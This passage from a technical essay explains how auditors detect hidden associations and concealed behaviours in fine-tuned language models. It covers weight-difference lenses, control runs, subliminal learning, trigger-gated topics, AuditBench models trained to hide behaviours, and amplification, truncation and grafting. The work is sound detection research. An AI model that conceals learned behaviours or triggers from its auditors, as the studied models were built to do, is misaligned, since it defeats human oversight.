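A random update consists of random numbers, with the same rank as the real update and the same size in every matrix. If it scores as high as the real one, the score reflects the geometry of the original model, such as an unusual internal representation of the word "Kelling". A real update can easily score higher than a random one, because almost any trained update differs from noise.

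A neutral run repeats the training procedure on texts about something else, such as recipes, keeping the number of texts, number of steps, learning rate and LoRA rank the same. The testers can then see what the procedure alone does to the score. But the recipes mention neither Voss nor Kelling, so the testers cannot tell from this comparison whether the model has learned a link between the two names or only the names themselves.

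Fine-tuning runs on other associations use texts in the same style to teach the model where other people live. These runs also teach it the general content of the texts, for example that the people in them tend to live in small harbour towns.

For a shuffled-pair run, the testers take the suspected texts and reassign the towns among the people. Voss might now live in Dunmore and somebody else in Kelling. Only the pairing changes, so every name appears as often as before and in the same sort of sentence.

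Here is how the comparison might turn out, with invented scores.

| Weight difference | Score for Voss and Kelling |
|---|---|
| Suspected fine-tune | 9.0 |
| Random updates (average) | 1.0 |
| Neutral runs (average) | 1.3 |
| Runs on other associations (average) | 2.1 |
| Shuffled-pair runs (average) | 8.2 |

The shuffled-pair runs show that most of the signal comes from the two names appearing repeatedly in the training texts. Only the remaining 0.8 could reflect the link, and whether that is more than chance depends on how much the score varies between shuffled-pair runs. A tester who used only the neutral runs would report a signal seven times the normal size without separating out the effect of the names.

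*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports a case of this kind, though in a model's activations rather than its weights. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then looked for a direction in the activations that carried this hint and measured how much editing the activations along it affected the model's later explanation of its answer. In the model with the largest effect, editing along this direction had a clearly larger effect than editing along random directions of matching geometry in all three repetitions. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hints reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the hint named, and a comparison with random directions alone would not have revealed this.

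In the same experiments, matching directions by length did not make their edits equal in size, so Eftekharizadeh recommends measuring the edits an intervention makes. For weight differences, this means checking that the control updates are as large as the real one in each layer, since updates of equal total size can differ greatly in individual layers.

If the texts call Voss a harbourmaster and describe Kelling's harbour, a shuffle that changes only the name of her town leaves much of the link between her and Kelling in place. If the testers reassign 200 towns at random, one person on average will get their own town back, so the testers should check that it isn't Voss.

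A shuffled-pair run serves as a control for the suspected pairing and also as a positive control, because it teaches the model a known link, here between Voss and Dunmore, through texts that closely match the suspected ones. If the score does not rise for Voss and Dunmore in that run, it probably could not have detected a link between Voss and Kelling in the suspected run.

### A preference hidden in number sequences

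Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used several of these controls in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on 100,000 of the rest. Although the student was fine-tuned only on numbers, it names the owl more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. This effect is called subliminal learning. The researchers then tried to identify the trait from the student's LoRA update alone.

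Their method, which they call a weight lens, gives each word w in a list of candidates the score

s(w) = Σₘ ‖τ̂_wᵀ ΔWₘ‖²

Here ΔWₘ is the change that fine-tuning made to matrix m. The sum runs over nine late layers and, in each layer, the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the running set of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The vector τ̂_w is the direction of the word w in that stream. To find it, the researchers averaged the original model's representation of w over four short phrases that end in w, such as "This is a cat", subtracted the average for the other candidates, and scaled the result to length one.

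The product τ̂_wᵀ ΔWₘ has one number for each input to the matrix, which measures how far the change makes that input move the output along the direction of w. The double bars with the exponent mean squaring these numbers and adding them up. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and fine-tuning had changed a single matrix by

ΔW = [0.3 0.4; 0 0.1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For a word in the direction (1, 0), the product is (0.3, 0.4) and the score is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. For a word in the direction (0, 1), the product is (0, 0.1) and the score is 0.01. Most of what this update writes lies along the first word.

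Amjith and colleagues applied the lens to 30 students whose teachers had a strong preference for one of six traits (owl, cat, eagle, crimson, teal and purple), with five students per trait. Among 12,688 English words, the trait ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the six students where it did not rank first, the top word was closely related to the trait ("kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student).

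The traits had a median rank of about 6,185 for random updates of the same matrix rank, close to the 6,345 expected by chance. Their median rank was 7,375 for neutral students, whose teacher was not told to love anything. So neither the model's geometry nor training on number sequences explains the result.

The researchers also tried to identify each student's trait from its answers, by ranking 30 possible answers by how much their log-probability had risen relative to a reference. The results depended heavily on the reference. Compared with the original model, the trait came first for only five of the 30 students, because related answers often gained more ("hawk" for eagle students, "scarlet" for crimson ones). It came first for one student when the reference was a neutral student, and for 17 when the reference was students with other traits in the same category. Comparing an eagle student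 with other animal students removes whatever all animal students have in common, which a comparison with a neutral student cannot do. The lens put the trait first among the same 30 answers for 25 students, without a reference.

An experiment with images shows even more clearly why comparing only with neutral runs can mislead. Amjith and colleagues used their students as the text encoder of an image generator and tried prompts such as "A rose.", for which the original generator often produced the student's colour anyway. In those images, the colour's share of the pixels rose from 43.8% to 47.6% with students trained to love that colour, and to 47.8% with students trained to love the other two colours. It did not rise with neutral students (42.7%). A comparison with neutral students alone would have suggested that the increase came from loving that particular colour, when learning to love any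 colour apparently had the same effect.

### One word or a pair

The study has no shuffled-pair run, and its data contain no named items to shuffle. But this control matters most for Mira Voss, because the weight lens scores one word at a time. If the fine-tuning texts mention Kelling often enough, "Kelling" may rank high whether they place Voss or someone else there. The score also adds up the effects of all possible inputs, so it does not depend on whether the name Voss has any particular influence. Because the score squares these effects, a change that pushes the model away from a word counts as much as one that pushes it towards the word.

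A version for pairs would need to include the first name. Testers could record the input xₘ that each matrix receives just after the model has read "Mira Voss", calculate τ̂_Kellingᵀ ΔWₘ xₘ, and add the results over the matrices. They would then do the same with other names and other towns, and take

link score = (Voss, Kelling) − (Voss, other towns) − (others, Kelling) + (others, other towns)

The subtractions remove any general push towards Kelling and any general effect of Voss's name. Amjith and colleagues did not test anything like this link score. It would only approximate what the model does, because changing one layer also changes what later layers receive. Interpreting it would still require shuffled-pair runs to show how large the score gets when the two names have no connection.

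### Students of teachers that hated the trait

The study has a control that keeps the item but changes the relation to it, though it has no shuffled pairs. Amjith and colleagues also trained students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, and students of teachers that only thought about owls or crimson all the time.

When the researchers asked for a favourite animal, students of owl-hating teachers named the owl in 0% of sampled answers, compared with 9% for students of owl-loving teachers. For crimson, the figures were 3% and 65%. Yet on these questions, the students of hating teachers gave the trait a log-probability 1.6 to 3.7 natural-log units higher than the original model did, making it about five to 40 times more probable. As with the facts that O'Neill and colleagues' models had stopped stating, the owl had become more likely without appearing in the samples.

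The 0% and the lens's 24 out of 30 come from different students, so comparing them doesn't show that the weights contain evidence missing from the answers. For 19 students of hating teachers, the lens in its standard form never put the trait in the top ten, and the median rank was 1,033. The top words included "coward" and "stressful". So for students of owl-hating teachers, neither the samples nor the standard lens picked up the owl, but there was a signal in the log-probability. That signal is not quite specific to the owl, because the researchers compared it with the original model, and a general rise for similar birds would look the same.

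The cat students behaved differently. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). When asked which animal they hate, two of the three students almost never named a cat, but the third named one in 60% of its answers. The teachers' hatred still left a trace in the weights of all three. When Amjith and colleagues extended the lens to all 36 layers and rescaled each matrix's contribution, "disgusting" ranked first among the English words for every student of a hating teacher, but for none of the neutral students or the 30 students of loving teachers.

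The researchers suspected that words for the hatred were crowding out the trait, so they tried phrases as candidates in this version of the lens. They combined each of 30 names with "love", "hate" or neither, which gave 90 candidates. The student's own phrase, such as "hate owl", now came first for 11 of the 19 students. By chance, that would happen for about one student in 90. This is a strong result, but the researchers chose these settings while trying to explain why the standard lens had failed. A test on new students, with the settings fixed beforehand, would be more convincing.

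In another measurement, the students' internal representations of unrelated images shifted towards the trait by a similar amount whether the teacher loved it, hated it or only thought about it. A neutral run would have confirmed that the trait had caused a real shift, and testers might then have reported a preference for owls. The results from students whose teachers hated the trait show that this measurement detects the topic and not the preference.

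### Some word always comes first

The lens ranks some word first for every update, even a random one, so a top-ranked word is not in itself evidence that there is anything to find. With 12,688 candidates, the highest score will also be far above the average by chance, typically by nearly four standard deviations if the scores are independent and normally distributed.

To decide whether a student has any trait, testers need to know how each student's highest score is distributed among students that have none. Amjith and colleagues estimated this distribution from ten neutral students. For each word, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of its score over these students, then expressed every student's score as a number of standard deviations above that mean. A student's detection score was its largest value for any word. They calculated the detection score of each neutral student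 in the same way, but compared it with only the other nine.

They report how well this works as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen student with a trait scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For 54 students with a trait and the 10 without, the AUC was 1.000 over the English words and 0.998 over the shorter lists of answers.

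Ten neutral students are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. None of them produced a false alarm at the threshold that detected 90% of the students with a trait, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation used for zero hits in a set of answers.

Testers who already suspect Kelling can compare its score in the suspected fine-tune with its score in the control runs, instead of using the highest score over all words. This test is more sensitive, but it is valid only if they chose the town before looking at the ranking.

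### How many control runs a p-value needs

Suppose the testers train K control runs, and the suspected fine-tune scores higher than all of them. If the link made no difference to the score, the suspected run would be one more draw from the same distribution, and each of the K + 1 runs would be equally likely to come out on top. The probability of this result is therefore 1/(K + 1). In general,

p = (1 + number of control runs that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

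With ten control runs, p can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, however far the suspected run scores above them. The testers need at least 19 control runs to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. If they check 200 links and divide the 5% threshold by 200 to allow for the number of tests, they need 3,999 control runs.

This limit applies to a verdict on one model. In Amjith and colleagues' experiment, all 54 students with a trait scored higher on the English words than all ten neutral students. If the runs were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be less than one in a hundred billion, so there is little doubt that the lens works on students of this kind. But an auditor who compares one suspicious model with the same ten neutral students still cannot get a p-value below about 0.09.

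Testers can get a smaller p-value by assuming that the control scores follow a normal distribution. A score five standard deviations above the mean of ten control runs then has a p-value of about 0.0005. But ten runs are too few to check whether scores that high are that rare, so most of the extra certainty comes from the assumption.

The formula also requires control runs that vary in every way the suspected run could have varied. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the random seed used to generate the number sequences affected subliminal learning much more than the seed used in training. Amjith and colleagues' neutral students appear to share one set of sequences and differ only in the training seed. If so, they vary less than independent runs would. For Mira Voss, each shuffled-pair run should have its own random reassignment of the towns.

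A control run also has to match in other settings, such as LoRA rank and system prompt, because a mismatch could produce a difference that has nothing to do with the data. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, students of wolf-loving teachers named a wolf in 50.4% of answers when the LoRA update had rank 32, but in only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. These students had trained with the model's standard system prompt, a short instruction placed before every conversation. When the researchers tested them without it, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%, not far above the reported baseline of 8.9%.

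How much rank matters probably depends on the model and the measurement. In another model, Amjith and colleagues found that the rise in the trait's log-probability hardly changed between rank 8 and rank 256. The lens did slightly worse at rank 256, where the trait was among the top ten English words for 10 of 12 students.

### Models trained to read weights

The weight lens can only rank words that testers put on its list. Several groups have instead trained language models to describe a weight difference in free text, using thousands of example fine-tunes with known contents.

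In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each with its own hidden topic. A model fine-tuned on basketball, for example, would bring up the sport only if the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They trained a LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. The adapter is a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model answer the question "What topic have you been trained on?" For one of their models, Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. The same models' answers without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses based on their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

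Each of these hidden behaviours links a code to a topic, and the adapter could report only the topic. When Goel and colleagues trained it to name the code instead, it failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. They suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be harder than finding the behaviour. A tester who used a similar adapter on Mira Voss's model might learn that the texts were about Kelling but not whom they placed there.

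The adapters also failed on unfamiliar kinds of content. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on fine-tunes that had learned news stories, compared with 1.00 for asking the model directly. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the method also loses accuracy when the fine-tunes it reads had a different learning rate or number of training passes. Part of the problem is that the adapter memorises its examples. On one set of fine-tunes, its training loss dropped to almost nothing within 300 steps, and its performance on new models then stopped improving. Adding blends of two fine-tunes to the examples raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points on the AuditBench models, which had been trained to conceal their behaviour.

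For a null result, it matters most that a reader reports nothing when there is nothing to find. An adapter always trained with the question "What topic have you been trained on?" has learned to name a topic every time. In their main text, Goel and colleagues report no test on a fine-tune without a topic. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) say in *Imprint Reader* that earlier readers readily produce made-up descriptions for updates that carry no information.

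Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this. They trained a complete 14-billion-weight model to read updates that each taught one fact or one behaviour. A quarter of the training examples were instead empty updates or random noise, for which the correct response was that the model had learned nothing. The reader quickly learned this response in training, but the main text does not give its success rate on new empty or random updates. Such updates are also the easiest cases. A neutral run's update comes from real training on real text, so a reader could abstain on noise and still invent something for a neutral run.

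The reader also identified only 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts, even though Chen and colleagues counted an update as read if any of 100 attempts produced the right description. They had checked before training the reader that each update had taught its fact or behaviour, so failed teaching can't explain these figures. If a reader with a sensitivity of 2% doesn't mention Kelling, testers who had given the link a 50% probability should lower it only to 49.5%.

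A control with swapped updates shows that the reader uses the weights. The log-probability of the correct description was 0.1255 natural-log units per token higher with the matching update than with another update of the same type, which makes a 20-token description about 12 times more probable. Testers must supply the description for this comparison, as they would for a log-probability, but it could detect a link that never appears in the reader's output.

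*LoRAcles* describes readers trained on up to 100,000 LoRA updates, each made from a few ordinary training documents. It reports the best results so far on AuditBench and the first real success at describing semantic triggers of hidden behaviours. It warns that the readers are prone to hallucination and bring out only the most prominent changes. They would therefore probably miss a single fact among many in a fine-tune.

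The model card for *LoRAcle*, a weight reader for a 30-billion-weight model, reports another swapping control. The reader's loss was lowest with the matching weights, higher with random noise, and highest with the weights of a different fine-tune. The wrong weights gave a higher loss than noise because they led the reader to a definite wrong answer instead of a guess, so the reader must be taking specific content from the weights. This control still doesn't show what the reader would report for a neutral run.

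Testers can check for themselves whether the signal is specific to this association by running the reader on their neutral and shuffled-pair fine-tunes as well as the suspected one, and counting how often it connects Voss with Kelling in each.

### Signals that do not transfer

Paul's main experiment used a simpler reader, a classifier that works from statistics such as the size and direction of the strongest components in each layer. Some of the updates came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Paul reversed the pairs so that the model learned to favour the harmful answer in some runs and the unhelpful one in others. The classifier distinguished these two objectives with an AUC of 1.00.

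That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test set for this comparison had only five updates. The updates for each objective also shared a random seed and differed mainly in the number of training steps, so the test updates closely resembled the ones used to train the classifier.

The classifier also separated harmful updates perfectly from "healthy" ones. However, Paul used DPO for the harmful updates and ordinary fine-tuning on good answers for the healthy ones, so the classifier could have succeeded by detecting DPO. Ruling this out would have required a control set of DPO runs with the preference pairs in their normal order.

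The transfer test gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Paul built ten more updates without any training, by taking directions for refusing less or flattering more from the model's activations and writing them into the weights. A classifier trained on healthy and DPO updates gave every one of these a lower score for harmful change than it gave any DPO update, an AUC of 0.00. These are extreme cases, since all the updates meant to weaken refusals left the model unable to write coherent text. But Paul seems right to conclude that a monitor built on one training method needs recalibrating before anyone relies on it for another.

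### Why narrow fine-tunes are easy to read

Most of these experiments use models fine-tuned on only one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves unusually obvious traces. The study compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the originals on the first few tokens of random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Words derived from the average difference still often revealed the subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, they included "Culinary". An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

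These differences are in activations, but they come from the changed weights, and their likely cause also affects weight scores. If every training text is about the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by favouring that subject whatever the input. Amjith and colleagues found such a constant shift in their student models. When they added one fixed vector to every token in the original model, its representations of unrelated images moved further towards the trait than the students' had.

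In the 2025 study, mixing ordinary training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, presumably because a constant bias towards baking worsens the model's predictions about everything else. In some cases, the mixing also made the model learn the intended content less well.

An association between Mira Voss and Kelling has to depend on her name, so it affects only the few inputs that mention her. A constant push towards Kelling would not be such an association, because it would act just as strongly when the prompt named somebody else. If the texts about Voss were a small part of a varied fine-tune, a method that looks for constant pushes could find nothing even though the model had learned where she lives. Testers who want to know how sensitive their weight score is should therefore plant their test associations in the same mixture of texts, not in separate fine-tunes.

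## What follows when the weights show an association and the behaviour does not?

Suppose the testers have asked about Mira Voss in every way they can think of, and the model names Kelling no more often than the reference model does. They then calculate a link score from the weight difference, and it is higher than the scores of all 19 shuffled-pair runs. The model may have learned that Voss lives in Kelling even though its answers don't show it. Other explanations also fit both results, and they make different predictions.

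| Explanation | What further tests should find |
|---|---|
| The weight signal is a false alarm | The score stops being unusual with new control runs, or when the testers repeat the fine-tune with another seed |
| The battery was too weak | Kelling's log-probability is slightly higher after Voss's name than after other names, and a much larger sample contains the town |
| The association appears only under conditions nobody tried | Nothing with the prompts tried so far, even in log-probabilities, but a clear answer with the right kind of prompt |
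| The association is stored, but no prompt can reach it | Nothing with any prompt, but the town appears after a change to the weights that contains no information about Voss or Kelling |
| The weights hold only something weaker, such as the topic | Kelling is more likely after anybody's name, and shuffled-pair runs often score as high |

If the signal is a false alarm or reflects only the topic, the model has not learned the association. In the other three cases it has, and the null behavioural result is misleading, although some people would dispute this for an association that no prompt can elicit.

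Several explanations can be true at once. Fine-tuning might make Kelling much more likely for everyone, with a slightly larger increase for Voss. The hardest explanations to tell apart are that the association appears only under a condition nobody has tried and that no prompt can elicit it, because the next prompt might still work. For example, Patil and colleagues edited facts out of GPT-J, and rewording the question recovered some of them.

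### Significant in one test but not in the other

Before choosing an explanation, the testers should check that the two results really conflict. The result from the weights is significant and the one from the answers is not, but the difference between them may not be significant either. Many researchers would call this pattern a dissociation, and Gelman (2005) uses a small example to show why that is a mistake. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant. Another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is not. The difference is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. It is therefore only 1.1 standard errors from zero, and chance could easily have produced it.

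Researchers often conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. Researchers made this mistake in 79 of them and correctly tested the difference between effects in 78. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found the mistake just as common in neuroscience a decade later, at least in studies that compare the sexes.

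### What happened in research on unconscious learning

Psychologists have spent decades on a similar problem. To show that people can learn or perceive something without being aware of it, they looked for cases where an indirect measure detects the knowledge but a direct question does not.

In one popular experiment, participants search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements of letters come up repeatedly, and participants gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. At the end, the researchers ask them which arrangements they have seen before. If they do no better than chance, the researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious.

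In *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015) collected 73 studies of this kind, with 181 analyses of awareness tests. Awareness was not significant in 78.5% of the analyses. It was significant in the other 21.5%, but only about 5% should have been significant by chance if nobody had been aware of anything. In the 96 analyses that reported enough detail, the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations (interval 0.24 to 0.37). It was still 0.16 when they left out every test that was significant on its own.

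The median sample was 16 people. A study of that size has only about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, and an 80% chance would require 84 people. The direct tests also had few trials, often no more than 24 or 40, while the search task usually had more than 500.

The average of 0.31 may be too high, because researchers often left out the details of non-significant results. When Vadillo and colleagues calculated how strongly each result supported awareness or unawareness, most favoured unawareness, but none strongly. The review therefore shows that the usual null result was far too weak to establish that participants were unaware, although it doesn't show that every participant was aware.

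Some researchers tried to solve the problem by analysing only the participants who had scored at or below chance on the awareness test. Vadillo and colleagues simulated this with a single memory, s, behind both measures:

speed advantage in milliseconds = 100s + 30e₁

awareness score = 0.3s + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors. The average speed advantage was 100 milliseconds among all simulated participants and still about 70 milliseconds among those who seemed unaware. Most of the participants who seemed unaware had the memory, but random error had lowered their awareness scores.

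Testers can make the same mistake by picking the links their questions missed and then looking for those links in the weights. O'Neill and colleagues chose their 54 silent pairs this way, but these made up at least 90% of the pairs in that condition, so the selection can't have changed the average much.

A second problem would remain even with large samples. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate it with newborn babies' weights. Boys are slightly heavier than girls on average, but someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time. Yet with 3,000 babies of each sex, the average weights will differ very clearly. An experimenter who compared these results might think that the averages are based on better information than the guesses, when both come from the same weights.

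Meyen and colleagues then repeated a famous experiment on numbers. They showed 24 people a number for 42 milliseconds, hidden between strings of random letters, and then a second number in plain view. People had to judge whether the second number was larger or smaller than five, and they answered 12 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five, a highly significant effect. When asked about the hidden number itself, they were right 54.9% of the time. The original researchers had found a similar pattern and interpreted it as unconscious processing of the number's meaning.

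To compare the two measures, Meyen and colleagues turned the reaction times into guesses. They classified each trial as "same side" if the person had answered faster than their own median time, and as "different side" otherwise. These guesses were also right 54.9% of the time. On d′, a standard measure of how well someone can tell two categories apart (0 means not at all), the direct answers scored 0.26 and the reaction times 0.25, so the indirect measure's apparent advantage had disappeared.

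The direct answers were significantly better than chance in this larger study. When the researchers reduced the data to seven participants with 112 trials each, to match the original study, the result was no longer significant, although d′ was 0.31.

They also reanalysed 15 influential studies that claimed an indirect advantage in 44 comparisons. The indirect measure had a significant advantage in only eight of these, while 35 had no significant difference and one had a significant difference in the opposite direction. Wherever they had to make an assumption, they chose one that favoured the original claims.

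The 35 non-significant differences do not prove that the measures were equally good, and Meyen and colleagues accept that a real indirect advantage may exist for some tasks. But Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, looked for such an advantage in three further experiments, using equal numbers of direct and indirect trials and a wide range of visibility. The indirect measure was never better than the direct one, and it was worse when the hidden number was easy to see. *Neural mechanisms of response priming do not support veridical unconscious processing* extends the criticism to measurements of brain activity, which are the closest parallel to looking inside a model.

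### Comparing weights and answers on one scale

Model testers should convert both measures to the same scale and test the difference between them directly. One suitable scale is how often a person's true town scores higher than a decoy from the same texts. The weight measure can be the link score, and the behavioural measure should be a log-probability where possible.

Suppose the fine-tuning texts cover 200 people. The weight score picks the true town for 116 of them, which is significantly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.03). The log-probability picks it for 108, which is not significantly better (p ≈ 0.29). To compare the measures, the testers look at the people for whom only one measure was right. If the weight score alone was right for 46 people and the log-probability alone for 38, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 45% of the time, so the testers would have no good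 evidence that the weights reveal more than the answers.

Amjith and colleagues' student models, which picked up a preference from number sequences, allow a real comparison of weights and behaviour. Among the same 30 candidate words, the weight lens ranked the trait first for 25 students, and the best log-probability method did so for 17. The p-value for this difference depends on how many students only one method got right, but the two totals put it between about 0.008 and 0.10. The weights probably have an advantage here, but a modest one.

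For a single link, such as the one between Voss and Kelling, the testers need planted associations. They can set both methods to the same false-alarm rate and count how many planted links each detects.

### The odds after conflicting results

Even if the two methods differ in sensitivity, the testers still have to decide what to believe about this model. Suppose they begin with even odds that it learned the association. The weight signal appears in 90% of models that have learned such a link and in 5% of those that haven't. The battery detects 80% of learned links and gives a false alarm in 2% of models without one. Then

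odds after both results = 1 × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.98) ≈ 3.7

The association is still 79% probable after the behavioural test finds nothing. If the test's sensitivity were only 30%, the last fraction would be 0.70/0.98 and the probability would be 93%.

| Sensitivity of the battery | Probability after the null alone | Probability after the null and the weight signal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 93% |
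| 80% | 17% | 79% |
| 95% | 5% | 48% |
| 99% | 1% | 16% |

To bring the probability down to 5% despite the weight signal, the battery would need a sensitivity of about 99.7%.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the methods make their errors independently. Among models that learned the link, the battery must miss it equally often whether or not the weights show a signal, and the same must hold for false alarms among models that did not learn it. This is probably not quite true, because a weak association is harder for either method to detect. In the extreme case, the battery also misses every learned link that has no weight signal. Only half of its misses then come with a signal, and the probability that the model learned the link falls from 79% to 67%. If instead all the battery's false alarms occur in models with a false weight signal, a null result makes a false signal less likely,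 and the probability rises to 86%.

The testers can avoid the assumption by counting how often their control models show a weight signal together with a behavioural null, separately for models with a planted link and models without one.

An error in the weight signal's false-alarm rate can distort the result more than a failure of independence. If one of 20 control runs gave a false alarm, the estimated rate is 5%, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. As the rate rises across that interval, the probability of the association falls from 99% to 42%.

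The rate also depends on which models count as lacking the association. Suppose the testers estimated the 5% from neutral runs, but the signal appears in 60% of shuffled-pair runs. If the realistic alternative is a model that has learned only the topic, the first ratio becomes 0.90/0.60, and the same two results give a 23% probability that the model learned the association.

### Changing the weights to bring out the answer

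Testers can also try to distinguish between the explanations by altering the model and repeating the question. If the altered model outputs "Kelling", the answer must have come either from what the weights already contained or from the alteration. The alteration is much less likely to be the source if it contains no information about Voss or Kelling, as with Holmov and colleagues' mask, which was trained on other facts.

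#### Scaling the weight difference up

The simplest alteration is to exaggerate what fine-tuning did:

θ(α) = θ^pre + α(θ^ft − θ^pre)

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one, and α = 2 gives a model whose weights have moved twice as far from the original. If the test battery was merely too weak, the link between Voss and Kelling should already be slightly positive at α = 1 and grow as α increases.

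Amplification can also work on the model's outputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces adversarial decoding, a method that amplifies the differences between the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to possible next tokens. In its simplest form, this kind of amplification amounts to

log P_α(token) = log P_ref(token) + α[log P_ft(token) − log P_ref(token)] + constant

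where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning raises the probability of "Kelling" from one in a billion to one in 100,000, setting α = 2 applies that rise twice. If other words hardly change, the town's probability becomes roughly one in ten, and a handful of samples would reveal the association.

Amplification works just as well on noise. If an unrelated town's probability rose by chance from one in a billion to one in 100 million, then at α = 9 the model would name that town about half the time. Scaling the weights is also risky because the model's computation is not linear and may break down when the weights are far from any that training produced. The testers therefore need to apply the same α to shuffled-pair runs and ask about other people, to see whether the model now places everyone in Kelling.

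#### Keeping the leading direction

Any weight difference can be written as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the input, u is what the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. This is the singular value decomposition, which orders the parts from strongest to weakest. For the small matrix used earlier to explain the weight lens, [0.3 0.4; 0 0.1], the strengths are about 0.51 and 0.06, so the first part accounts for nearly 99% of the squared size. Truncation keeps only the first part of each matrix.

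Truncation should work if the strongest part contains what fine-tuning taught and the weaker parts contain whatever keeps the model from showing it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested it on the 56 AuditBench models, which have concealed behaviours. Truncation improved substantially on earlier methods for models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but did little better than the baseline for those that had learned from demonstrations. Adversarial decoding performed about as well as truncation.

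Ordinary questioning also did worst on the models trained on demonstrations. If the weight method and the battery tend to fail on the same models, their errors are not independent, and the testers should measure the combined pattern separately for each kind of training.

*Watch the Weights* also finds that the leading directions of a weight difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours. In models that had unlearned a topic, monitoring these directions detected when the model was dealing with that topic with up to 95.42% accuracy, and steering could recover "unlearned" information. The recovery is stronger evidence that the information was still stored, because detecting a topic doesn't require the model to have kept any particular fact about it.

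Truncation suits a model with one planted behaviour better than a model that learned where 200 people live. The leading direction of the second model's update might contain little more than a general tendency to talk about harbour towns. Voss's link could lie in a weaker direction, which truncation would delete. A null result after truncation is therefore weak evidence, and the testers should also try keeping two, four or more directions. If the town appears, they should check that it appears more often than in truncated shuffled-pair runs.

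#### Grafting part of the fine-tune into the original model

Scaling and truncation change the whole model. Nief and colleagues developed a more selective method, dynamic weight grafting, which uses the fine-tuned weights for some words of a prompt and the original weights for the others. They taught four open models invented film casts, then grafted the fine-tuned weights at chosen positions in a sentence about an actor.

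Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two positions gave accuracy near zero, like the original model's. In some cases, one position alone was enough. The pattern also held, more weakly, when the researchers fine-tuned one model on 20 Wikipedia articles about new films.

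A graft might restore only the skill of completing that kind of sentence, so the researchers used the reversal curse to make a control that had the skill without the fact. A "task" model learned each pair of actors in one order only, while a "relation" model learned both orders. Grafting parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token restored most of the ability to answer in the order that only the relation model had learned. In Gemma and Llama, the important parts were the feedforward networks, which process each position separately, and the matrix that writes out the result of attention. These parts must have added mostly the missing fact, since the task model already had the skill of completing the sentences.

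These models could state the facts before grafting, so the experiment doesn't show that grafting can recover an association missing from the model's behaviour, but it suggests a way to try. If the texts about Voss changed how the model processes her name, and later training suppressed the answer at the end of the prompt, the testers could graft in the fine-tuned weights at her name and keep the original weights at the end. They should also make the same graft from a shuffled-pair run. The grafted model should then favour whichever town that run paired with her.

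A failure to produce "Kelling" is hard to interpret here too. Nief and colleagues report that grafted models sometimes gave most of their probability to common words such as "the", perhaps because mixing the weights left the prediction uncertain. The testers should therefore check where "Kelling" ranks among all towns, as well as whether the model produces it.

#### How many settings the testers tried

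An alteration that contains no information about Kelling can still produce the town's name by chance. Suppose the testers try 20 values of α with ten levels of truncation, or 200 combinations, and the texts mention 200 towns. If each combination made the model favour a random town, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would favour Kelling. If the testers selected that combination because it favoured Kelling, the result would not be evidence that the model had learned the association.

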